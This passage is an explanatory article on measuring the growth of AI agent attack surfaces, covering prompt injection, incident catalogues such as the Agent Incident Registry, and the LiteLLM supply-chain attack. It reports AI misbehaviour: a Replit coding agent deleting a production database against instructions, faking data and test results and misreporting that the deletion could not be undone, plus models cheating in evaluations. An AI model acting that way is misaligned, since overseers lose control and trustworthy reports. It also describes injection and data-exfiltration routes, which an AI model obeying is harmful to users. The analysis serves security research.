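# Measuring the growth of AI agent attack surfaces from incident catalogues and threat surveys

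## What is an AI agent's attack surface, and what can be counted?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps, to reach a goal. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) quotes a European Union definition on which such systems act with limited human interaction "to fulfill goals rather than isolated tasks". Tool access is the permission and the interface by which an agent reads data or acts outside the model, for example by sending email or running commands. Every tool adds to the agent's attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can put something into the system, get something out of it or make it act. Researchers, vendors and public bodies try to track the growth of this surface by counting reported incidents, published software flaws, suspicious web pages and answers to questionnaires.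 These counts measure different things, and the differences are easiest to see by building up an example agent one tool at a time.

### From email to the command line

An agent might read a user's unread email and write a summary, without being able to send or delete anything. An attacker needs only the user's address to put text in front of the model, but gains little by doing so. The summary might leave out a warning from the bank or repeat a false request for payment, but the user would still have to act on it. If the agent can also send mail, an attack can cause harm without the user acting on the summary. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which the user asks for a summary of unread messages, one message contains an instruction to forward tax documents to a stranger, and the agent forwards them.

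If the agent can also browse the web, an attacker no longer needs an address to write to and can plant instructions in any page the agent might open, including a forum post or a shared document. OpenAI calls the resulting surface "effectively unbounded". Browsing can also leak private data, because requesting a web page sends a message to whoever runs the server, and the agent can include private text in the URL. Where the user has logged in to other services, the agent can do much of what the user could do there, such as sending money or deleting files in the cloud. In OpenAI's own testing, a planted email contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it sent the resignation letter.

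The last addition is a command line, which lets the agent run programs on the computer. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands of their choice on someone else's machine, among the outcomes that become possible once an agent has a tool of this kind. The command line gives the agent some new material to read, such as files and program output, but its main effect is to make attacks through existing routes more harmful. An email that could previously spoil a summary can now lead to stolen passwords or a wiped disk.

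Users and developers often give agents tools that other people wrote. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. The specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) allows a server to run on the user's own machine or as a remote service. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to learn a task. Because the agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions, an attacker who writes a malicious skill does not have to trick the agent into treating data as instructions.

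### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text written by an attacker that a language model treats as an instruction. Brodt and colleagues call it direct when the attacker is the user, typing into the application, and indirect when the user is the victim and the attacker plants the text in content the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A job candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve it for interview. The line can be made invisible to people, for instance by using a colour close to the background, and images and audio can also carry instructions. One poisoned page can affect every user whose agent retrieves it, so the number of poisoned pages is a poor measure of the number of victims.

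Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, objects in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that many people now apply it to jailbreaking, in which someone tricks a model into saying what its makers trained it to refuse. Brodt and colleagues treat the two as separate steps of an attack that often occur together. Injection gets the attacker's text in front of the model, and jailbreaking gets past a refusal if there is one. An injected instruction to forward an email may not need a jailbreak, because forwarding an email is an ordinary request. A tally that mixes the two will include many jailbreaks that involve neither a tool nor a victim.

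### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

A language model works on a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts what comes next. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the body of the stranger's email all sit in that sequence. Developers put labels around each part to mark its source, and they train models to give some labels more authority than others. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) <!-- -->

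ranks such labels among useful engineering practices, but the authors of that survey add that they "do not create a hard security boundary".

Databases once had a similar problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers largely cured this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the user's text apart, so that the database engine can never interpret the text as a command. David C argues that language models offer no such place to put the cure, because inside the model there is only ever a next token to predict. He therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". (A confused deputy, in security, is a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into using on their behalf.)

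*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) supports this account with experiments. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different source labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activity, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening in which the model had reasoned before it answered. With correct labels, the classifier gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's own reasoning. The average was 83% with all labels removed and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as user text, which shows that the style of the passages outweighed their label. Those figures come from one conversation and one model, gpt-oss-20b, though Ye and colleagues report similar patterns elsewhere. Across 1,000 attempts to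 make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where their measure of role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a preprint by independent researchers, go further and claim a proof that perfect prevention is impossible inside such a model. Part of the argument is a standard result from statistics. Suppose a classifier must decide from the model's internal representation whether a piece of text is trusted, and both cases are equally common. Its lowest possible error rate is

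½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when trusted and untrusted text look identical inside the model to 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the best possible classifier is still wrong 5% of the time. That would be poor protection against an attacker who can keep trying; Willison calls 95% "very much a failing grade" in web security.

The proof is weaker than its headline claim. The overlap is obvious for single words, since "the" has the same starting representation wherever it comes from, but Pant and colleagues assume it for the deeper layers, where the model has combined words with their context. Their result concerns guarantees, not how often attacks succeed in practice, and it does not apply where a separate program decides which tool calls to allow. Still, OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in solving prompt injection because it sells a browser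 agent, also thinks the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

### Measuring the surface

Software engineers were measuring attack surfaces long before agents existed. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed counting a system's "attack opportunities" in place of its bugs or vulnerability reports. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, turned the idea into a procedure. They write the attack surface as a triple, ⟨M, C, I⟩:

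- M is the set of entry points and exit points, the functions through which data comes into the system or leaves it.
- C is the set of channels, the connections an attacker can use, such as network sockets.
- I is the set of untrusted data items, stored things such as files and cookies through which an attacker can pass data to the system or receive it.

A plain count of these would mislead, because a function that runs with administrator rights is more useful to an attacker than one that does not. Manadhata and colleagues therefore weight each item by the damage it could allow, divided by the effort needed to access it. They add up the weights within each set to get three numbers, which they used to compare two mail servers and, separately, two file-transfer servers. They warn that the numbers do not measure the quality of the code. A system with a large surface may have few flaws, but an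 attacker who finds one can do more with it, for less effort.

The email agent nominally fits this scheme, with its mail-reading function in M, its connection to the mail server in C, and the stored messages in I. But Manadhata and colleagues weight data items by type, so a file, which can contain executable code, scores higher than a Windows registry entry, which cannot. For a language model, any readable text can contain an instruction, so weighting by type is no longer useful. Adding a browser adds perhaps one function to M, but it also adds most of the public web to I.

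The weights on functions have a related problem. Manadhata and colleagues call a function an indirect entry point if it receives outside data from another function. Nearly every tool in an agent is an indirect entry point, because the model reads outside text such as an email and then writes the input for the next tool it calls. A harmless-looking function for reading mail can therefore lead to any damage that the command line allows. Even in ordinary software, Manadhata and colleagues could not trace indirect entry points automatically. They recorded some for the mail servers and none for the file-transfer servers, and described their measurements as underestimates. Adding up the tools individually also misses how they combine. An agent with three sources of text and four possible actions has seven items but twelve routes from a source to an action, and a fifth action adds one item and three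 routes.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a cruder test, but it looks at combinations. He warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch the data and send it away. The email agent meets the test as soon as it can send mail. Willison's own example is GitHub's MCP server, which could by itself read public issues that anyone can file, access private code repositories and publish changes. He thinks MCP makes such combinations more likely by encouraging users to mix tools from different sources, and no single vendor can then fix the vulnerability. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes a rule from Meta based on the same three properties. An agent may have two of them without human approval,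 but needs a person in the loop to have all three.

The trifecta is a test for data theft, so it can miss other attacks. An attacker can get an agent to delete a disk even if the agent has no private data and no way to send anything out, and the resignation letter did not depend on stolen data either. The trifecta is also a yes-or-no test, which makes it more useful for deciding how to set up an agent than for measuring how fast the attack surface of many agents is growing.

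### Five things to count

In practice, people count things that are easier to observe than the attack surface itself. Reports often use words like "threat" or "incident" for five of these things without distinguishing them.

| What is counted | Example with the email agent | Where the count comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed interface | Strangers can reach the agent's mail tool over the internet | Scans of tools and servers |
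| Vulnerability | A flaw in the mail tool lets a crafted message run code | Vulnerability databases |
| Demonstration | A researcher makes the agent forward a test inbox | Research disclosures |
| Attempted attack | A live web page contains hidden orders for agents | Web monitoring |
| Realised harm | A real user's tax documents reach a criminal | Incident catalogues and threat surveys |

An exposed interface is a point that outsiders can reach, whether or not it has a flaw. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit. Many known vulnerabilities have a CVE, a public identifier for a single software vulnerability. A project or vendor may also disclose a vulnerability in a security advisory, usually with a fix. A demonstration is a researcher's proof that an attack works, with no real victim.

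An attack is "in the wild" if real attackers attempt it or carry it out, outside research and testing. It does not have to succeed. Pustozerova and colleagues take their definition of an attack from an international standard, which covers any attempt to steal, alter or disable an asset, or to gain unauthorised access to it. Realised harm means that a real party suffered an actual consequence. Some of this harm is recorded in incident catalogues, which are maintained lists of reported events with rules for admission and labelling. Threat surveys are questionnaires, usually paid for by security vendors, in which organisations report the harm they have suffered, their fears and their readiness.

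Even "incident" has no fixed meaning. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the OECD, an intergovernmental body, for a definition that requires harm, and note that other definitions include near misses. Events also don't always pass through the five in order, from exposure to harm. In 2025, for example, a coding assistant on the software platform Replit deleted a production database against explicit instructions, as Help Net Security reports, and no attacker was involved.

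One event can also appear in several counts. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. The flaw, known as EchoLeak, has a CVE identifier. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) list it as "demonstrated" in *The Agent Incident Registry* because they found no documented harm to a customer. Anyone adding the totals from a vulnerability database, a list of research disclosures and that registry would count EchoLeak three times.

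## How does a reported attack become a catalogue entry?

Written rules can stop a single catalogue from counting EchoLeak more than once. The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) is a good example because Kumar and colleagues published its rules with the results. They froze AIR for analysis on 5 September 2026, when it held 487 records of events disclosed since 2022.

### From 602 leads to 487 records

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including older incident databases, CVE lists, write-ups by vendors and independent researchers, threat intelligence, academic papers, press reports and court records. They collected leads by source and never by type of attack, according to the registry's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026). A search for "prompt injection" would mostly find prompt injections, so the mix of attacks in the catalogue would reflect the search terms.

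To qualify, an event must involve either generative AI or an autonomous machine, such as a driverless car. It must also involve something particular to agents, such as tool use, retrieval of outside documents or delegated authority. The rules exclude deepfakes, bias audits, disputes over training data, older classifiers that decide eligibility, and jailbreaks that only make a model say something.

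The search produced 602 candidates. To find duplicates, Kumar and colleagues looked for shared identifiers, shared sources or quotations, matching vendors and dates, and similar titles. The curator then checked each proposed match by hand. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. Without this step, the catalogue would have been 24% larger while covering the same events.

Each record needs a source that the team could fetch and a sentence, quoted word for word from that source, that establishes the event or the flaw. The team preferred sources from the vendor, researcher, court or regulator involved. When only a secondary report was available, they could admit the record at medium confidence, as they did for 30 of the 487. Another 52 leads had no supporting source that the team could fetch, so they quarantined these and left them out of all the statistics.

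The quotation rule guards against invented or misremembered incidents, but a quotation proves only that a source made a claim. Kumar and colleagues did not reproduce the attacks, so the "Verified agent incidents" that Enkrypt AI advertises on the registry's front page are verified only as having been reported.

A record can represent an event, a campaign, a coordinated advisory or a vulnerability. Several reports of the same event share a record, as do the malicious files of one campaign. A vulnerability and its later exploitation get separate records only if the exploitation has its own source and whether it harmed anyone must be judged separately. Suppose a researcher reports a flaw in an email agent in March and criminals use it to steal documents in June. A news report on the thefts would justify a second record, but another blog post about the flaw would not.

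Every record has a permanent identifier of the form AIR-YYYY-NNNN, modeled on CVE numbers. If the curators merge two records, the retired identifier becomes an alias for the surviving one and is never reused. They correct mistakes in the existing record and note the source of each correction. They review the live registry every week, so comparing totals over time requires frozen versions.

### The labels

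One curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second person then reviewed all 487 records with those labels in view. Such a review can catch mistakes and omissions, but a reviewer who sees a plausible label may accept it without asking whether they would have chosen it themselves. The usual test of a labelling scheme is to have two people label the same records separately and calculate how far they agree beyond chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

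κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of records on which the two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of records but would agree on 80% by chance, kappa is 0.5. Kumar and colleagues report no kappa because their second review was not independent, so it is unknown how closely another team would reproduce AIR's labels.

In Enkrypt AI's slightly different account, a rule engine classifies each record and a curator reviews the result. The two accounts may refer to different labels, since the paper also describes fixed rules that generate some fields.

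The label that Kumar and colleagues call disclosure class records how an event became public. It has four values:

- In the wild: someone observed a real attack or an attempt at one.
- Safety failure: the system went wrong, or nearly did, without any attacker to trigger it.
- Responsible disclosure: a flaw in a released product came to light through a report to its vendor.
- Research demonstration: researchers set out to show that an attack works.

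Realised harm is a separate yes-or-no label because attacks in the wild can fail and research demonstrations can cause harm. In one demonstration, which Kumar and colleagues marked as realised harm, attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not consented.

Causal role records who or what took the consequential action. The agent may have acted, the AI system may have been the target, or a person may have acted on the system's output. A small fourth category covers cases where someone only elicited a response. The boundaries are not always clear, and Kumar and colleagues flagged the causal role of 113 records as debatable.

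Autonomy has four levels: assistant, approval-gated copilot, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. The curator judges the level by what the system did during the incident, regardless of how its maker advertises it. The Remoteli bot, for example, was fully autonomous: it monitored incoming text and published posts in a continuous loop without anyone approving them.

In AIR, "attack surface" means the kind of system involved. The field has twelve possible values, including coding agent, browser agent, enterprise assistant, MCP server, skill or plugin, and memory store, and a record can have several. This is much looser than using the term to mean all the points where an attacker can get in. If records about browser agents doubled, that would show that people had published more about them, but not whether a typical browser agent had gained new entry points.

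The registry also has little information about tools. Kumar and colleagues report that the field for tool access is "unknown" in all 487 records, although Enkrypt AI describes each record as covering what the agent "could touch" and the scheme has a field for capabilities. AIR therefore cannot show directly whether incidents increase as agents gain access to email, browsers or the command line.

### Coding EchoLeak and the Replit deletion

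In EchoLeak, the victim started a conversation with Copilot, which then retrieved the attacker's email and could leak data. The victim did not need to click on the email. Kumar and colleagues code the level of autonomy as "assistant" because Copilot was answering a request and had no continuing task of its own. They code the outcome as "demonstrated", even though the paper they cite for the case has "real-world" in its title.

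Most details of the Replit deletion come from the customer, a business founder, whose account The Register relays in *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page adds that the agent reportedly produced fake data and false test results, and wrongly claimed it could not undo the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive apologised. Kumar and colleagues call the agent semi-autonomous because it ran several consequential commands without approval for each one while working on a task the user had given it.

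Kumar and colleagues state the autonomy and outcome of both cases, and the other values in the full coding follow from their definitions.

| Label | EchoLeak (AIR-2025-0039) | Replit deletion (AIR-2025-0061) |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure class | Responsible disclosure | Safety failure |
| Causal role | Agent acted | Agent acted |
| Autonomy | Assistant | Semi-autonomous |
| Attack surface | Enterprise assistant | Coding agent |
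| Trigger | Indirect prompt injection | Autonomous action without an adversary |
| Realised harm | No | Yes |

The least certain value is EchoLeak's disclosure class. Responsible disclosure fits better than research demonstration because EchoLeak was a flaw in a released product and has a CVE identifier. The causal role is clearer because AIR has a rule for attacks that need no click. Under that rule, the agent acted if the system makes the harmful request without a human choice in between.

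AIR includes 92 safety failures, such as the Replit deletion. They make up nearly a fifth of the catalogue, and a count of attacks has to exclude them.

### OWASP's ten risk codes

AIR also labels its records with codes from the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of types of risk published in December 2025 by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. To use the list as a labelling scheme, Kumar and colleagues had to decide what evidence each code requires.

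| Code | Name | Evidence that AIR requires |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | An attacker's content redirects the agent's goal, decisions or actions |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, within its permissions |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | Someone abuses credentials, delegation or inherited privileges |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A skill, MCP server, package, model or other component is hostile or compromised |
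| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Code or commands run where they should not be able to |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted stored content affects what the agent does later |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone fakes, alters, replays or intercepts a message between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | A fault spreads across agents, sessions or workflows |
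| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A person relies on wrong or deceptive output and takes the harmful step |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | The agent acts harmfully or deceptively outside its authorised scope |

Prompt injection has no code of its own. It will usually appear under ASI01, which describes the effect of an attack, but an injection that plants a false memory also fits ASI06. The Replit deletion is also hard to place, because the agent had technical permission to delete the database, which suggests ASI02, but was explicitly told not to, which suggests ASI10.

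AIR allows several codes per record. The 451 records within the scheme's scope carry 964 codes, an average of 2.14 each, and 350 of them have more than one, so adding up the ten categories counts most events at least twice. Another 36 records, mostly failures of perception or planning in machines without generative AI, are out of scope. Fixed rules alone supplied the codes for 175 records, with no earlier judgement by the curator.

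Enkrypt AI says that AIR makes the claim that goal hijack accounts for most in-the-wild incidents "a query, not an opinion". A query can test that claim for the incidents in the registry, but Kumar and colleagues warn against using the code counts to rank risks or to estimate how common each one is in the world.

### LiteLLM: one record, over 119,000 downloads

LiteLLM is a Python library that connects software to many language models. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the public index that Python programmers install packages from. The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and other keys and sent them to the attackers.

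Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, trace the attack to a security scanner called Trivy in *Security Townhall Updates*. Their release system ran Trivy automatically without specifying a version, and it kept the credentials for publishing LiteLLM where the scanner could read them. When a compromised version of Trivy ran, the attackers obtained the credentials and published their own LiteLLM releases.

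Reports of the LiteLLM attack differ on how often the compromised packages were downloaded and how long they were available. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives over 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine. *LiteLLM Hack*, from FutureSearch, whose researcher discovered the attack, gives 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. InfoQ's news article *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports over 40,000 downloads. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the packages were live for about 40 minutes, while *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer*, from the security company Sonatype, gives at least two hours.

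The two precise download counts differ mostly because they cover windows of different lengths. FutureSearch's figures work out at about 1,020 downloads a minute and PyPI's at about 780. The windows differ because the two sources disagree about when the quarantine began. FutureSearch puts it at 11:25 UTC, 46 minutes after the first upload, but on PyPI's timeline the malware wasn't reported until 1 hour and 19 minutes after upload. PyPI's figure is probably the better one, because PyPI imposed the quarantine itself and published its account nine days after the attack, whereas FutureSearch published the next day.

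Neither figure is a count of victims, because an automated build system may download the same package many times a day. According to FutureSearch, one of the two malicious versions ran its malware during installation, but the other ran it only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy component. Some people who downloaded the second version therefore came to no harm. Still, The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* quotes the recruiting company Mercor as saying it was one of thousands of firms affected.

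Under AIR's counting rule, all of this is one record. It would still be one record if only ten people had downloaded the package, and it carries the same weight as the Replit deletion, which hit one company. Kumar and colleagues chose this unit deliberately and warn that equally weighted incidents do not necessarily affect equal numbers of people. The rule keeps a single incident from adding 119,000 to the total, but it also means that attacks could become much larger without changing the count.

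The boundaries of the event are also debatable. Datadog Security Labs describes the LiteLLM attack as part of a campaign that had already hit Trivy, the JavaScript package index npm and the security company Checkmarx. Three days later the campaign reached telnyx, a Python library for telephony. AIR's rules allow a record for either an event or a campaign, so the curator has to decide where the event or campaign ends. In October 2026, after AIR's freeze, LiteLLM (2026) reported that its own release pipeline had built, signed and published another malicious version. That attack is easier to separate because it had a different route and different potential victims, and it would presumably get a new number.

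The March malware did not need a language model to work, and the same attackers used the same kind of malware on telnyx. LiteLLM falls within AIR's scope because agents and MCP servers depend on it, but telnyx is a telephony library and would not obviously qualify. If developers add agent features to more ordinary software, more of the ordinary attacks on it will qualify for AI catalogues, and the counts will rise even if attackers do nothing new.

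### Why other catalogues reach other totals

AIR is a commercial project. Anaconda (2026), which sells a platform for AI development, announced in August that it had bought Enkrypt AI, whose product finds and reduces security risks in companies' AI systems. Kumar and colleagues work for Anaconda and disclose that it sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest that they say bears on what they collected and how they coded it. A security vendor benefits from a long list of frightening incidents, although AIR works against that interest by separating harm from demonstration. Kumar and colleagues plan a correction process independent of Anaconda, but it was not yet running at the freeze.

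Most of the other catalogues come from organisations that do not sell security products. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database, and the OECD runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. MITRE, a non-profit that operates research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, which describes techniques for attacking AI and includes case studies. OWASP keeps a tracker of agentic exploits and incidents. Emmanuel Guilherme Jr keeps a public index, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, whose front page names no employer or sponsor.

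| Catalogue | What one entry stands for | Demonstrations with no victim |
|---|---|---|
| AIR | An event, campaign, advisory or vulnerability | Included, with a label |
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm | Only if they amount to a near harm |
| OECD monitor | A group of news articles about one event | Possible, as hazards |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | An example of attack techniques in use | Included, as exercises |
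| OWASP tracker | An exploit or an incident | Included |
| Guilherme's index | A publicly disclosed security incident | No separate column |

The AI Incident Database relies on human editors. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The editors do not try to establish whether every allegation is true. They group reports of the same incident under a single number. For example, twelve reports are grouped under the case in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

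*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that the AI Incident Database accepts a risk as an incident only once it has materialised in an event. By then the editors had a backlog of "issues" that failed this test. An unexploited vulnerability would normally fail it too, so much of what AIR contains would not qualify. But the database covers all of AI, including self-driving car accidents and algorithmic discrimination, so its totals are not counts of agent incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) put the total at over 750 incidents, and the numbering has since passed 1,800.

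Unlike AIR, which relies on people, the OECD's monitor relies on software. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process in use since November 2024. The system takes events with AI-related tags from Event Registry, a news service. A small language model discards those that look unrelated to incidents and hazards, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

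This process can produce several entries for one attack when news outlets report on it again. The March compromise of LiteLLM has at least three in the OECD's monitor. *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026) covers the package itself. *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), added a week later, is about the breach at Mercor, but its machine-written explanation also covers a separate leak of source code from Anthropic. The monitor added *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) in August.

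The August entry also gives a figure of 434,000 software pipelines. That is more than three times PyPI's count of downloads, so it must include something besides direct downloads. It might include copies that companies had stored on their own servers, or pipelines that depended on LiteLLM but never installed a malicious version.

Survey results can also become entries. The OECD's *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns* (2025) summarises a report by SailPoint, which sells identity-security software. SailPoint reported that 80% of companies using agents had seen them behave unexpectedly. Treating the OECD's total and SailPoint's survey as independent evidence would count the same survey twice.

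Kumar and colleagues class ATLAS among the schemes that organise techniques rather than events. Its case studies are useful if they illustrate how an attack works, so the tenth example of a familiar technique may add little, even if that attack did more damage than the other nine.

Guilherme's index has over 7,000 entries, more than fourteen times as many as AIR. It covers generative AI in general, so an entry does not have to involve an agent. Its columns include a CVE identifier and a severity rating that goes down to "Info", but none for whether anyone was harmed. Its front page gives no rules for admitting or merging entries, so it is impossible to say exactly how much each difference contributes to the gap in size. The choice of unit alone could have a large effect, because a coordinated advisory that covers ten flaws is one record in AIR but could be ten rows in a list organised by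 CVE.

A catalogue with a narrow enough inclusion rule will be very short. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has 44 entries. It includes only cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, so an attack that deceives an agent into doing what it takes to be its job would not qualify.

Consistent rules matter more than a catalogue's size for measuring growth. The OECD changed its method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries to match. Until it finishes, a rise across that date could come from the new method. The OECD also plots incidents as a share of all AI news, and has noted that this share fell even as incidents seemed to attract more attention.

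## How much real harm do the catalogues record?

Of AIR's 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realised harm. That share depends almost entirely on how events became public, so it is not the chance that an agent, or an attack on one, will hurt somebody.

| Disclosure class | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
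| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

Events in the wild and safety failures account for 202 records, of which 179 (89%) involve harm. Responsible disclosures and research demonstrations account for the other 285, of which 5 (2%) do. The overall share is the average of these two figures, weighted by the size of each group:

(202 × 0.886 + 285 × 0.018) / 487 ≈ 0.38

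The weights depend on what people chose to publish and what Kumar and colleagues could collect. If researchers published another 100 demonstrations without a victim, the share would fall to 184 of 587, or 31%, even though agents would be no safer. If Kumar and colleagues had left out disclosures and demonstrations, the share would be 89%.

The shares within each class don't measure danger either. When an agent ignores a malicious email, nobody has anything to report, so an attack in the wild is much more likely to become public if it worked. The success rate of real attacks could therefore be far below the recorded 84%. Kumar and colleagues note that people seldom report safeguards that held, and for 390 of the 487 records the sources don't mention how any safeguard performed.

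The five harmful disclosures and demonstrations show how low the threshold for realised harm can be. One is the demonstration that ran code on 16 users' machines. In another, researchers found 11,908 credentials that still worked, and the affected vendors had to replace or revoke keys. In a third, Microsoft's Copilot returned private code and live secrets from its cache. AIR records the same "yes" for these as for the loss of a company's database. It has fields for financial loss and for whether the damage was reversible, but too few sources give this information for the fields to be useful, so the registry can't be used to calculate total harm.

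### From 38% to 24%

AIR has 44 records of driverless cars and other autonomous machines without generative AI, and 43 of them involve harm. Leaving out all 44 lowers the overall share of records that involve harm to 141 of 443, or 32%.

Kumar and colleagues' main analysis covers only generative systems in which the agent itself took the consequential action. Of its 336 records, 81 (24%) involve realised harm. The 24% figure is better for a question about agents, but the analysis excludes more than half of the harmful records in the catalogue. It would presumably exclude an attack like the one on LiteLLM, because the malware did the damage without any decision by an agent.

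Kumar and colleagues give two intervals for the 24%. One treats the records as independent, as if each were a separate draw from a large pool of similar reports. It uses Wilson's formula for a proportion:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 81/336, n = 336 and z = 1.96, the value for a 95% interval, the result is 20% to 29%.

But the records are not independent. A researcher who specialises in demonstrations will supply many records without a victim, and a news site will supply many with one. Kumar and colleagues therefore also used a cluster bootstrap, grouping the records by the website of their first source. A program draws websites at random, each with all its records and with repeats allowed, until it has as many websites as the original list. It calculates the share of the drawn records that report harm, then repeats this many times to see how much the share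 varies. The resulting interval is 15% to 38%, about as wide as Wilson's formula would give for only 50 independent records.

Even this interval may be too narrow, because records from different websites can involve the same vendor, campaign or research team. It also can't account for unpublished events.

### One researcher's August

Removing the largest source, the research site embracethered.com, raises the share from 24% to 31%, so the site must supply at least about 70 of the 336 records, or a fifth. Removing the ten largest sources raises the share to 40%, which is outside even the wider interval.

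The site belongs to Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher who published a report a day on flaws in AI tools in August 2025. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, including four on the coding tool Windsurf and three each on Devin, Google Jules, Amp and Amazon Q Developer. If each post became one record without a victim, that month's work alone lowered AIR's share of harmful incidents from 26% to 24%. It also made Windsurf look worse than products that Rehberger tested less or not at all.

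Enkrypt AI warns visitors to the registry, "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked." The warning applies to other catalogues too. Of the 44 incidents on METR's list, 21 come from Anthropic's recent system cards, the documents that describe its new models, and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Another 18 come from METR's own evaluations. METR had found more than 100 solutions in which a model cheated, and kept only those it thought most interesting. A company that published nothing about its agents' misbehaviour would look better on such a list than Anthropic does.

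### Does autonomy cause harm?

In AIR's main analysis, 8% of the records about assistants involve realised harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. Splitting the same 336 records by disclosure class suggests that this gap may reflect differences in disclosure rather than autonomy making agents more harmful. Each cell gives the number of records with realised harm out of the cell's total.

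| Disclosure class | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Safety failure | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Responsible disclosure | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
| All | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

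Only 7 of the 83 assistant records (8%) are safety failures or events in the wild, compared with 33 of the 59 records for fully autonomous systems (56%). These percentages almost match the shares with realised harm, so the difference in harm between assistants and autonomous systems could come almost entirely from how people learned of the incidents. Most of what is public about assistants comes from researchers looking for flaws, and their work rarely causes harm.

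Within a class, the pattern is much less clear. Among safety failures, 13 of 16 incidents with fully autonomous systems involved harm, compared with 16 of 17 with semi-autonomous ones. Among events in the wild, fully autonomous systems had the higher share, at 17 of 17 compared with 24 of 35. The gap among events in the wild is probably too large to be chance, but it could come from the labelling, because an agent that an attacker failed to hijack may have done less during the incident to justify a high autonomy rating.

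Kumar and colleagues also made an adjustment called direct standardisation, using the full catalogue of 487 records. They asked what share of each autonomy group would involve harm if every group had the same mix of disclosure classes as the catalogue as a whole. For each group, the calculation is

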